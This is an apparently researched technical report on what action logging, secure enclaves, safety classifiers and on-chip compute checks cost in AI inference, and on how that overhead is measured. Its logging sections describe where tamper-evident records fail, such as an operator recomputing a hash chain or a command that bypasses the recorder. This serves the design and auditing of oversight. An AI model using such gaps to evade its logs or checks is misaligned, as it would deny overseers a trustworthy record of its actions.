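# What logging, secure enclaves and hardware-enforced checks cost in AI inference

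## How AI inference works and where safeguards add cost

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output, such as an answer, a piece of code or an instruction to an outside tool. A developer trains a model once, but inference happens every time someone uses it. The arithmetic runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, called accelerators. A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A provider is any company that serves a model to users, whether or not it trained the model, and it has to earn back the price of its accelerators from the tokens they produce.

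Besides output, regulators, customers and developers want records of what an AI system did, hardware that outsiders can verify, and safety checks that the operator cannot quietly remove. All of these take time, energy, memory or chip area, and the amount depends largely on where they interrupt inference.

### One request from prompt to reply

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request, such as a question typed into a chat service, through vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. A front-end server splits the text into tokens and passes them to an engine, which puts the request in a queue. The engine runs in a loop of short steps. In each step, a scheduler selects the requests to work on, the host (the server's ordinary processor) copies their inputs to the GPU and starts the computation, and the GPU runs the model once over all of them. The host then adds a new token to each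 reply in progress and checks whether any reply has finished.

A new request begins with prefill, in which the GPU processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the reply. The GPU also stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the entire conversation for each new token. Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic. The work done by attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the prompt quadruples it.

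In the next stage, decode, the model writes the rest of the reply one token at a time. Each token needs another full pass through the model and adds its own entry to the KV cache. A pass involves little calculation, but the GPU still has to read all the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from its memory. Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Less LLM Serving*, calculate how long this takes for a small model with 7 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights fill 14 gigabytes, and Nvidia's A100 GPU reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds. The GPU's arithmetic units are idle for most of that time.

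Batching uses the idle units by applying the weights to many users' tokens each time the GPU reads them from memory. Modern servers do this continuously. *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes each short step as advancing many requests by one token in parallel. Requests join as they arrive and leave when they finish, without waiting for the rest of the batch. But larger batches and longer conversations both make each step take longer, according to *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026). Each active conversation's KV cache also takes up GPU memory, and when that memory runs out, new requests wait.

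A model too large for one GPU has to run on several, commonly through tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across the GPUs and requires them to exchange results at every layer. When a model works as an agent, its reply may be a tool call, such as a request to search a database or run a command, rather than text for a person. The software around the model carries out the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back as a new request, perhaps dozens of times before the task is done.

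### Why a delay nobody notices can still cost users

Engineers describe the user's experience with two numbers. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between a request's arrival and the first token of the reply, including any wait in the queue. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average interval between later tokens. Lian and colleagues put the usual targets for chat at 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds for TTFT and 50 to 100 milliseconds for TPOT. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) takes six tokens a second as typical reading speed. A TPOT of 50 milliseconds gives twenty tokens a second, so the text arrives comfortably faster than most people read.

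The provider cares about throughput, the number of tokens per second a machine produces across all its users. More precisely, it cares about what Agrawal and colleagues call capacity, the maximum load the machine can sustain while meeting its latency targets.

An invented example shows how a safeguard's delay affects both users and throughput. Suppose a decode step takes 10 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each user in the batch, though real step times are less regular. With 80 users, a step takes 50 milliseconds and the machine produces 1,600 tokens a second. A safeguard then adds 5 milliseconds to every step. If the provider keeps all 80 users, each gets a token every 55 milliseconds, which is still three times reading speed, so probably nobody complains. But the machine now produces about 1,455 tokens a second, a loss of 9%. If the provider has promised a token every 50 milliseconds,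 it has to cut the batch to 70 users. Those 70 see no change, but the other 10, one in eight, need room on another machine.

If *L* is the promised time per token, *a* is the fixed part of the step time and *d* is the added delay, the number of users the machine can serve falls by a fraction *d*/(*L* − *a*). The same delay therefore causes a larger loss when the promised time is shorter.

If the same 5-millisecond delay occurred only once, before the request joined the batch, the GPU would lose no time, because it would be processing other users' tokens in the meantime. The effect of a delay therefore depends on how often it occurs and whether the GPU has to wait for it, as well as on its length.

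Lian and colleagues point out that when an agent calls a model in a tight loop, nobody is watching for the first token, so the time to finish the whole task matters instead. A small pause at each call adds up over the rounds of a task. When hundreds of such tasks run at once, completion time depends mostly on the machine's throughput.

### The safeguards and whom they guard against

An action log records what an AI system did. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, define an action as any discrete step, such as a tool call, an approval, a request to another agent or a change to a file or database. Their log keeps the action the model proposed, the rules it was checked against, the person who approved it, the command that ran, what changed as a result, and the origins of the data and code involved. A log that leaves out detail can be useless. *Auditable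 Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. Sources disagree on whether to log the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also record reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy problems and may be covered by a provider's ban on customer logging.

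Investigators need a log that an intruder on the machine, or an operator with a motive to falsify it, cannot change undetected. An ordinary file can be changed without a trace, so the stronger designs use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, making later changes detectable. An intruder who controls the machine can still add false entries, and the chain cannot reveal an action that never reached the recorder. Logging happens on the host at the tool call, between one model reply and the next.

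A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. On an ordinary server, the prompts, replies and weights sit unencrypted in memory. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) list the cloud company, its administrators and other tenants of the same machines as parties who might exploit this. That could harm users whose prompts contain medical or financial records, and developers whose weights were expensive to train. Cryptographic methods can in principle compute on data without decrypting it, but Chrapek and colleagues judge them impractical for language models. *OTRO* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services on enclaves instead.

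An enclave is of little use to customers unless they can verify that it is there. Attestation provides a signed hardware report that lets them check which software is running in the enclave before they send it anything. The report doesn't show that the software is harmless, and it covers only what the hardware measures. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), customers using servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs cannot yet verify the software that controls the routes between GPUs.

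Enclaves mainly affect the links between chips, because data must be encrypted as it travels from one protected chip to another. The link between the processor and the GPU carries inputs, finished tokens and commands. A command that tells the GPU to run a piece of work is called a kernel submission, and one decode step can need many. The link between GPUs carries the partial results of tensor parallelism.

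A safety classifier is a model or small calculation that classifies prompts or replies as harmful or harmless. The adversary here is the user, for instance someone seeking help with a biological weapon, and the classifier protects the people that user might hurt. The simplest form is an extra model pass. The classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) labels each prompt as safe or unsafe before the main model receives it, so its running time adds directly to TTFT. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) adds another classifier for the output and measures the overhead as the extra tokens that both classifiers read and write.

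Later designs are meant to avoid the extra pass. A linear probe, as in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), takes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already computed, which requires very little computation compared with running another model. A probe can also serve as the first stage of a cascade, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses for Google's models. The probe checks all the traffic and passes only doubtful cases to a classifier that requires more computation. The total added computation then depends on how often the probe flags a case.

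An on-chip check is circuitry in the accelerator that measures, permits, limits or blocks its use. The party under suspicion is now the chip's owner. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) surveys mechanisms that could report how much computation a chip has done, show which chips its owner has wired together, establish its location, or stop it from running without a licence. Location is the most topical of these because of chip smuggling in breach of US export controls, the subject of *Tracking AI Chips* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, but the customer installs it, so an owner who wants to hide a chip's location can choose not to.

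Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building licensing into the chip itself, with thousands of small "security blocks" scattered through it. Each block holds an allowance that starts at zero when the power comes on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. At zero, the block stops the piece of essential logic it controls. Petrie aims to resist a well-funded group trying to unlock chips in secret and, more ambitiously, a state doing so openly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes a separate processor beside the chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, to verify or enforce rules about how the chip is used.

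### Four kinds of cost

These safeguards can cost a provider time per operation, lost throughput, extra hardware and one-off engineering. The mix differs along the request's path.

| Point on the path | Safeguard | What it adds | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before prefill | Input classifier | An extra model pass | Time per request; GPU capacity for the classifier |
| Link between processor and GPU | TEE | Encryption of data and commands | Time per operation; lost throughput if the GPU waits |
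| Link between GPUs | TEE | Encryption of exchanged results | Lost throughput |
| During decode | Output classifier or probe | A judgement on the reply as it grows | GPU capacity, very little for a probe |
| Tool call | Action log | An entry with its fingerprint | Time per action; storage |
| The silicon itself | On-chip check | Extra circuits | Chip area; design work |

Time per operation is the delay that a safeguard adds each time some event occurs, such as a log entry or a kernel submission. Part of it may be fixed and part may grow with the amount of data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) separates the two for enclaves. The distinction matters because the fixed delay of a submission is spread across all the requests in a batch, so it has little effect on a busy server, whereas the time spent encrypting traffic between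 GPUs grows with the traffic.

A safeguard reduces throughput only when it makes the GPU wait or do additional work. A log entry written while a tool runs may slow one agent slightly without reducing the GPU's throughput, but a delay inside the decode step holds up the whole batch. Knowing how many microseconds a safeguard adds per event is therefore not enough to work out how many fewer users a provider can serve.

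Some of the extra hardware is used by the safeguard itself: disks for logs, chip area, GPUs for a classifier. A classifier that shares the main model's GPU also leaves less memory for the KV cache, so the GPU can serve fewer users at once. The rest of the extra hardware replaces lost throughput. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) notes that serving more requests within their delay limits on the same hardware lowers the cost per query, so serving fewer raises it. A provider whose machines lose a share *x* of their throughput needs 1/(1 − *x*) times as many machines to serve the same demand, so a 20% loss requires 25% more machines.

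One-off engineering is work the provider or chipmaker pays for once, regardless of traffic, such as designing the log, training the classifier, adapting the serving software or redesigning the chip. Its cost per token becomes negligible when spread over enough tokens, which favours large providers when the same rule applies to everyone. It can also reduce the other costs. Yin and Wang trace much of the slowdown they studied to serving software written as if transfers between processor and GPU added little delay. A provider that pays to rewrite that software once will lose less throughput afterwards.

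## How the overhead is measured

To measure a safeguard's overhead, researchers run the same system with and without it and compare the results. Published overheads for GPU enclaves range from zero to more than 60%. Much of that range comes from differences in the researchers' choice of baseline and how heavily they loaded the machine.

### Changing only the safeguard

In a paired comparison, the machine, disks, model and load stay the same and only the safeguard changes. Asad and Grunseid did this on one server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Their normal and confidential runs started from the same system disk, used the same GPUs and copy of the model, and differed only in their launch settings. For the confidential runs, they switched the GPUs to confidential mode and encrypted the virtual machine, the simulated computer in which the serving software runs. They always changed these two settings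 together, so their figures measure the combined overhead but not the separate shares from the processor and the GPUs.

Any other difference between the two runs can make the overhead look larger or smaller than it is. For their GPU tests, Chrapek and colleagues rented confidential and ordinary Azure machines with the same model of GPU and processor. They found overheads of 4.4% to 7.5%, small enough that a difference in how Azure sets up the two types of machine could noticeably change the result.

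Researchers also have to choose which unprotected system to use as the baseline. For enclaves on ordinary processors, Chrapek and colleagues measured an overhead of 5.5% to 10.7% against a bare machine, but only 3.0% to 7.0% against an ordinary virtual machine, which is slower than a bare one. A provider that already uses virtual machines would see the smaller overhead.

The choice of baseline matters far more in *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which tested a product that adds protection inside a confidential virtual machine. The paper reports no overhead compared with a confidential virtual machine that lacked the product. It reports a throughput overhead of 35% to 63% compared with an ordinary virtual machine and a GPU in normal mode, using short requests of 128 tokens in and 128 out. A customer deciding whether to use enclaves at all needs the second comparison.

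van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Crimes*, count it as an error to build part of a safeguard's requirements into the baseline. They checked 50 papers on software defences from leading security conferences and found an unsuitable or missing baseline in 12.

Even identical settings can mislead, because the best setting may differ between the two modes. Yin and Wang served a 27-billion-weight model on an Nvidia B300 with a scheduling feature that speeds up normal mode but slows down confidential mode:

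| Scheduling feature | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| On (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

Confidential mode reduces throughput by 21% when the feature is on in both modes and by 1% when it is off in both. But a provider would choose the faster setting for each mode, so throughput would fall by 9%, from 4,522 to 4,104 tokens a second. Agrawal and colleagues warn about the same problem in tests of serving software, where researchers often tune their own system carefully and leave the one they compare it with on default settings.

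Measuring the overhead of each part of a multi-part safeguard takes more than two runs. Bindschaedler and colleagues test five versions of their action log. The first is a plain text log, and each later version adds one layer: a fixed event format, a hash chain, grouping of entries into batches, and publication of each batch's fingerprint on a blockchain. The difference between one version and the next is the overhead of the added layer. Because the first version already writes a log, the comparison measures the overhead of making a log tamper-evident but not the overhead of logging itself.

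### How much load to apply

A server with idle time can absorb a safeguard's extra work without losing throughput. If users request only 800 tokens a second from the invented machine described earlier, it delivers 800 tokens a second with or without the safeguard that adds 5 milliseconds to every decode step. With the safeguard, however, each token takes 25 milliseconds instead of about 17, and about 20 users are in the batch at any moment instead of 13. A test that measured only throughput would put the overhead at zero, even though the safeguard reduces the number of users the machine can serve at the promised speed from 80 to 70.

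In one of their B300 tests, Yin and Wang capped arrivals at 1.19 requests a second and measured 1,193 tokens a second in normal mode and 1,180 in confidential mode, a loss of 1.1%. At about 1,000 tokens per request, the cap would have held output near 1,200 tokens a second on any machine that could keep up. In a throughput test on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, confidential mode reduced output by 25%, from 5,282 to 3,981 tokens a second.

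Load explains only part of the gap between 1% and 25%. The two tests used different models, and Yin and Wang do not state how many requests were running at once in the second test. They also attribute some of the larger loss to more frequent small transfers between processor and GPU. Still, a provider that planned its capacity around the 1% figure could run out of machines at peak hours.

Van der Kouwe and colleagues found this mistake in 16 of the 43 papers where it could arise. Those papers treated the drop in throughput as the overhead even though the processor may have been partly idle. The researchers recommend loading the machine fully or, if that isn't possible, reporting how busy the processor was in both runs.

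Tests at full load can mislead in the other direction if nobody checks the delays. Agrawal and colleagues report that throughput gains claimed for earlier serving systems often vanished in practice, because they depended on loads at which some users waited unacceptably long. The most informative test for a provider therefore raises the load step by step until the machine misses its latency target, once with the safeguard and once without. The difference between the two stopping points is the capacity lost to the safeguard.

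### Closed-loop tests and headroom

In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) raised the load in this way but did not set a latency target. They rented a single H100 GPU from Google Cloud and served two models, Mistral-7B and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model.

Their main test was closed-loop, meaning the load generator keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one only when an old one finishes. Throughput rises with that number until the machine saturates and additional requests have to wait. They averaged three trials at each number of requests.

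| Model | Requests in progress | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 1.54 requests/s | 1.32 requests/s | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 32 | 0.97 requests/s | 0.84 requests/s | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 40 and 50 | 1.01 requests/s | 0.84 requests/s | 17% |

Delays measured at a single load level can be a poor guide to overhead, especially when only one mode is saturated. For Qwen3, confidential mode saturated at about 32 requests in progress and normal mode at about 40. At 32 requests, the median TTFT was about seven times as long in confidential mode (20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 in normal mode) because only the confidential machine had a queue. At 40 and 50 requests, with both machines saturated, the difference was under 10%. For Mistral, the median TTFT at 32 and 48 requests was about a fifth lower in confidential mode, even though throughput was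 also lower.

Wang and colleagues also tested fixed arrival rates of 10 requests a second for Mistral and 5 for Qwen3. Average TTFT rose by 22% and 28%, respectively. These increases probably reflect little more than the loss of throughput, because requests arrived far faster than the GPU could handle them. The reported speeds imply that replies were about 1,000 tokens long and that the GPU completed about 1.5 Mistral requests a second, so the queue must have grown throughout the test. Even in normal mode, the average TTFT for Mistral was 280 seconds.

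The throughput results from the same test are more useful. Mistral's output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second and Qwen3's from 994 to 820. Wang and colleagues give these drops as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the lower, confidential-mode figure. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. The higher percentages show how much capacity a provider must add to restore its original throughput. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15% to 25% spare capacity, or headroom, on similar single-GPU machines, then testing with real traffic.

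### Giving an agent the same load twice

An agent workload is hard to repeat exactly, because the model's own output determines how many further calls the agent makes. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent twice with the same requests, arrival times and random seed. Tiny rounding differences from how the GPU batches its work caused the agent to take different steps in each run. The number of model calls for the same request differed by about 13 on average, although a typical request needed only 17. Average latency was 25% lower in one run than in the other. If the researchers had switched on a safeguard for the faster run, it would have seemed to make the system faster.

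One method is to record an agent's run and replay it. The replay tool sends the recorded prompts in the same order, makes the model produce the recorded replies, and waits as long as each outside tool originally took. Replayed requests took within 3% of their original time on average, and recording added 0.1% to latency. Researchers could use this method to measure the overhead of an enclave or a classifier under an agent's load. It is less suited to action logs, because the logging happens during tool calls and the replay doesn't run the outside tools.

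### Traps in confidential mode

Confidential mode also makes the measuring itself harder. Asad and Grunseid list several problems that they ran into on the B200.

Programs that ran earlier can leave a confidential GPU in a state where it appears fully busy and draws more power but produces fewer tokens. For this reason, one early run showed an overhead of 16% on a workload where the true figure was 2%. The machine is now restarted before every run.

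Nvidia also restricts the usual measurement tools, because precise timings could reveal something about the protected data. The GPU's event timers, which programs normally use to time work, can return negative durations in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid use a different clock on the GPU or count tokens over a period of wall-clock time. The faulty timers can also slow the system down. Some serving software times several versions of a calculation at startup and keeps the fastest, but with bad timings it may keep a slow one. The measured overhead then includes a delay that better software would avoid.

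Nvidia's profiler, which normally shows how long each piece of GPU work takes, turns off GPU tracing in confidential mode. Researchers can still trace the host processor, or put the GPU into a debug mode that reveals the timing of each submission. Debug mode adds its own overhead, so Asad and Grunseid use traced runs only to see where the time goes and measure throughput in separate runs without tracing.

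Small overheads are also hard to distinguish from random variation. Asad and Grunseid estimate that a single run can be off by about two percentage points in either direction. For the same model, load and request length, one pair of runs gave an overhead of 4.8% and another gave 1.1%. When they ran each mode five times and compared the medians, they got 3.6% in one session and 2.8% in another. In some of their single runs, confidential mode was slightly faster, which is almost certainly noise. Van der Kouwe and colleagues found that 38 of the 50 papers they examined gave no indication of this kind of variation.

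The measured overhead can also depend on which part of a run researchers time. Yin and Wang report a 13% loss for one model over a whole benchmark and a 26% loss for the same model once the server had warmed up. They changed some other settings between the two tests, but attribute the difference partly to start-up effects that lowered the first figure.

### What medians and percentages leave out

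The median delay is the one that half of all requests exceed, so a safeguard can make a minority of requests much slower without changing the median. If a safety classifier sends one prompt in 50 to a second check that takes 2 seconds, the median barely moves and the average rises by only 40 milliseconds. But an agent that makes 20 calls to the model has a one-in-three chance of triggering the second check at least once.

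Engineers report the median delay and also the 99th percentile, which only one request in 100 exceeds. Agrawal and colleagues showed that the two can move in opposite directions when they tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The median time per output token (TPOT) was 1.3 times lower than with ordinary decoding, but the 99th percentile was 1.16 times higher.

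TPOT is an average over a reply, so it can hide a long pause. Chrapek and colleagues left the most extreme token times, about 0.64% of the samples, out of their plots for processor enclaves to reduce noise. That's reasonable for showing typical speed, but a 500-token reply would contain about three of these slow tokens. The H100 results from Google Cloud include only averages and medians, so they can't show whether confidential mode lengthens the worst delays.

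Percentages also depend on what the researcher divides by. The fall from 5,282 to 3,981 tokens a second on the B300 is a 25% loss of throughput but a 33% increase in time per token. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of about 35% for both throughput and time per token at their largest batch. A 35% loss of throughput would normally mean about 54% more time per token, so the two percentages probably have different denominators.

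A GPU with a higher relative overhead can still have a shorter absolute delay. Yin and Wang measured the delay when a server copies a conversation's KV cache from the processor's memory back to the GPU. Confidential mode increased TTFT by 43% on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower GPU, and by 131% on the B300, from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The delay was still shorter on the B300, by a factor of 1.74. The B300 shortened everything except the encrypted transfer, so the transfer made up a larger share of the delay.

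### Who ran the tests

Several of these researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing.

| Study | Who ran it | GPU | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company | B200 | Mostly single runs; five per mode for the main result |
| Yin and Wang | Phala, a confidential-computing company | B300 | Single runs |
| Schambach and colleagues | TU Dresden; Scontain, which makes the software tested; the cloud provider STACKIT | H200 | 500 requests for each place in the batch |
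| Wang and colleagues | Anonym, part of Mozilla | H100 | Three trials per closed-loop level |
| Chrapek and colleagues | ETH Zurich | H100 | At least 1,000 tokens per test |

Commercial interest seems to affect which figure each paper puts first more than which figures it includes. Asad and Grunseid lead with an overhead of 1% to 3% for a well-configured system, but they also report losses of 30% to 40% with standard software. Schambach and colleagues emphasise that their product adds no overhead to a confidential machine, but the same charts show the much larger overhead of the confidential machine itself. Yin and Wang publish some of the largest losses, along with the software changes that recover much of them. They had the B300 for a limited time and couldn't repeat most of the tests, so they draw conclusions only from large differences, the smallest being 13%.

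### What a reported overhead should state

A provider or regulator can use an overhead figure only if it comes with:

- the baseline, including whether it already contains part of the safeguard, and whether the researchers tuned both systems;
- the hardware, the model and the software versions;
- the lengths of prompts and replies, the number of requests in progress or their arrival rate, and how close the machine was to saturation;
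- throughput and delay in absolute units for both runs, with the formula behind any percentage;
- the median and the 99th percentile of TTFT and of the time between tokens;
- the number of runs and the variation between them;
- who paid for the test, and whether they sell the safeguard.

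## What action logging costs in time and storage

Recording a tool call usually takes well under a millisecond, and the GPU can work on other users' requests in the meantime, so ordinary logging adds little delay and barely reduces throughput. A log of the model's text also takes up little storage. The overhead becomes large when each action must wait until its record is saved, or when outsiders want to check the model's own computation.

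### From a tool call to a tamper-evident entry

Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a database table. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a recorder between the agent and its tools captures the request and its outcome. Capturing them does not by itself reveal tampering, and none of the later steps detect a command that reached the database without passing through the recorder.

The recorder then serialises the entry, turning it into a string of bytes. The same entry must always give the same bytes, or an intact log could look altered. JSON, a common text format for logs, doesn't ensure this because it allows the same fields in any order. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a version of the binary format CBOR that permits only one encoding of each entry.

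Hashing a log entry produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Any edit to the entry changes the fingerprint, so someone who kept the original fingerprint can detect the edit. Chaining puts each entry's fingerprint into the next entry. An intruder who deletes, inserts or reorders entries then breaks a link, except at the end of the log, where no later entry contains a fingerprint to check against.

A bigger weakness is that someone who controls the storage can change an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints, leaving the chain consistent. The change can be detected only if someone else holds a copy of one of the original fingerprints. Nakrani (2026) acknowledges this weakness for a similar log in *AuditWeave*.

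Batching makes such copies practical. After every 100 entries, the recorder builds a Merkle tree by hashing the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. The root depends on every entry in the batch. The operator can prove that an entry belongs to the batch by showing only about seven other fingerprints, one for each level of the tree. The recorder also hashes each root together with the previous batch's result, so a missing batch can be detected.

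Writing log entries to disk protects them from crashes but not from tampering. An operating system usually holds new data in memory before saving it, and a power cut before then destroys the newest entries.

Anchoring sends the batch's fingerprint to a place the operator can't alter, such as a public blockchain or an independent timestamping service. If the operator later changes an anchored entry and recomputes the chain, the new chain won't match the anchor. Anchoring also exposes a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent histories and shows a different one to each side of a dispute. It doesn't protect entries written since the last anchor or check whether an entry was accurate when it was written.

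Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The chain exposed edits and deletions everywhere except at the final entry. Batching exposed them there too, but only anchoring exposed forks. These results assume that the verifier has fingerprints or copies that the intruder couldn't change.

### Time and money per entry

The same researchers timed the five versions of their log described earlier, using 10,000 invented events and repeating the test 30 times on an Apple computer.

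| Version of the log | Median time | 99th percentile | Bytes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON text | 20.3 µs | 30.7 µs | 272 |
| Fixed event format in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 10.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 76.8 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle batches of 100 | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With signed anchors | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per entry, 27 more than a plain text log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that it "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that figure is the total. Nearly all of the increase comes from the hash chain, and the faster format partly offsets it.

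The median time per entry does not reflect the work of closing a batch. One entry in 100 takes around 30 milliseconds while the recorder builds the tree and signs the anchor. Averaged over the batch, that is 0.3 milliseconds per entry, about six times the median. If the recorder did this work in the background, the agent would not have to wait for it.

The table probably also leaves out the time taken by disk confirmation and encryption. A median of 6 microseconds is too short for the recorder to have waited for a disk to confirm each write, and none of the five versions adds encryption. The invented events may differ from real ones too. When the researchers replayed five runs of a real coding agent, the full system added only 14 microseconds to the 2.4 that a plain log took, but those runs contained just 38 events.

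The price of anchoring depends on which blockchain the operator uses and how often. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation anchoring required on a test network, then calculated the price per 100,000 entries on Ethereum and on a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum.

| Entries per anchor | Time between anchors | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
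| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The times are based on one action a second, and the dollar figures on fixed network fees and an ether price of $2,500. On the cheaper network, even anchoring every 10 seconds costs about 0.02 cents per entry.

### The same microseconds as a share of something larger

Nakrani reports that tamper-evident recording took 93 times as long as the baseline, compared with 2.3 times for Bindschaedler and colleagues. The absolute times are similar, but Nakrani's ratio is higher because the baseline only appended items to a list in memory, which took 0.24 microseconds per event. Nakrani's log took 22.42 microseconds per event, so one processor core can record about 44,600 events a second.

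An operator will care more about logging's share of the total time a task takes. XPerf, a tracing tool by Wang and colleagues, records the timing of every call and the model's input and output tokens. It added 0.1% to request latency and used less than 5% of a processor core and 2 GB of memory.

Logging often comes with checks that take longer than the logging itself. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) timed a system that validates each task before and after it runs, issues a single-use permission, writes audit entries and saves a checkpoint. This added 33.3 milliseconds per task, which is 1.1% of a 3-second model call or 11% of a 300-millisecond one. The test used stand-ins for all model calls, so a system whose validators are models would take much longer.

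Prifti and colleagues identify disk writes as the main source of overhead, but one audit entry took 127 microseconds and one checkpoint took 672 microseconds. Most of the 33.3 milliseconds must come from repeated writes or from work they didn't time separately.

A recorder can also monitor the operating system instead of the tool calls, which catches commands hidden inside scripts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on three coding tasks and measured slowdowns of 0.4% to 4.9%, averaging 2.9%. The average is only a rough guide because each task was run three times per setting, and identical agent requests can differ by far more than that from one run to the next.

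### What makes logging expensive

To keep a record of every action even if the machine crashes, an operator has to wait until each entry is saved to disk before letting the tool run. Waiting also helps protect the log from tampering. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which an intruder alters entries that are still queuing for the disk. Some systems prevent these attacks by sending each entry to protected hardware before the machine continues, which slows a busy machine considerably.

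A one-millisecond delay barely slows an agent that acts every few seconds. Delays matter more in operating-system logging, because programs may open files and start processes thousands of times a second. Zhao and colleagues built Nitro, a logger for this setting. It signs each entry immediately, replaces the signing key so that a later intruder can't re-sign old entries, and writes the entry to disk afterwards. In stress tests, Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems. One of those, QuickLog2, used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the program it was recording.

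When entries arrive faster than the log can save them, the operator has to drop some or stop the work. In stress tests, QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its entries and Nitro lost at most 2.2%. Stopping the work keeps the log complete, but the agents then can't work when the log is unavailable, which is about 43 minutes a month at 99.9% availability. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design keeps running when the blockchain is unreachable, which lengthens the period whose entries an intruder could rewrite.

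Simultaneous writers cause a different delay, because each entry in a chain needs the previous entry's fingerprint and writers have to take turns. Nitro instead gives every processor core its own key and running fingerprint. In one test with 16 threads, whether cores had separate chains accounted for 80% of the variation in running time, and the way the logger buffered entries accounted for most of the rest. However, separate chains don't establish the order of events between them.

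Old entries also take time to check and search. Nakrani's software verifies 100,000 entries in 1.2 seconds. A server that logged 11 actions a second for six months would accumulate about 170 million entries, which would take more than half an hour to verify at that rate. Finding the relevant entries can be harder. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, searching the text of a plain log for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching a structured log by field returned only the relevant entry.

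Logging takes the most storage when it records the model's internal numbers instead of its text. In a hypothetical model with 32 layers, each of which passes on 4,096 two-byte numbers, saving them takes 262 kilobytes per token, about 65,000 times as much as the token itself. A server producing 5,717 tokens a second would fill about 130 terabytes a day.

### How much there is to store

Text is far smaller. A server that writes 5,717 tokens a second, a little more than the fastest B300 result given earlier, needs 4 bytes for each:

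5,717 × 4 bytes × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 GB a day

Over six months, that comes to about 360 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk. Action entries would add only about 0.5 GB a day, assuming one tool call for every 500 tokens, which is about 11 entries a second, and 512 bytes per entry.

Full agent traces are larger than output-only logs because they include everything the model reads. Wang and colleagues' traces averaged 4.6 MB per request, and the largest, from a research agent, reached 27 MB. Their system wrote 80 KB of timing data and 250 KB of tokens per second. At that rate, a server would store 28.5 GB a day and 5.2 TB over six months, 14 times as much as the output-only log. These traces still omit tool-call arguments.

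Much of the log is probably repetition, because an agent sends the whole conversation to the model at every call. If each call adds *k* tokens, the inputs to *n* calls contain *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 20 calls that add 2,000 tokens each, a log of every input holds 420,000 tokens, although the final conversation is 40,000 tokens long. A log that saved each piece once and referred to it by its fingerprint would need about a tenth of the space.

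### Letting an auditor re-run the model

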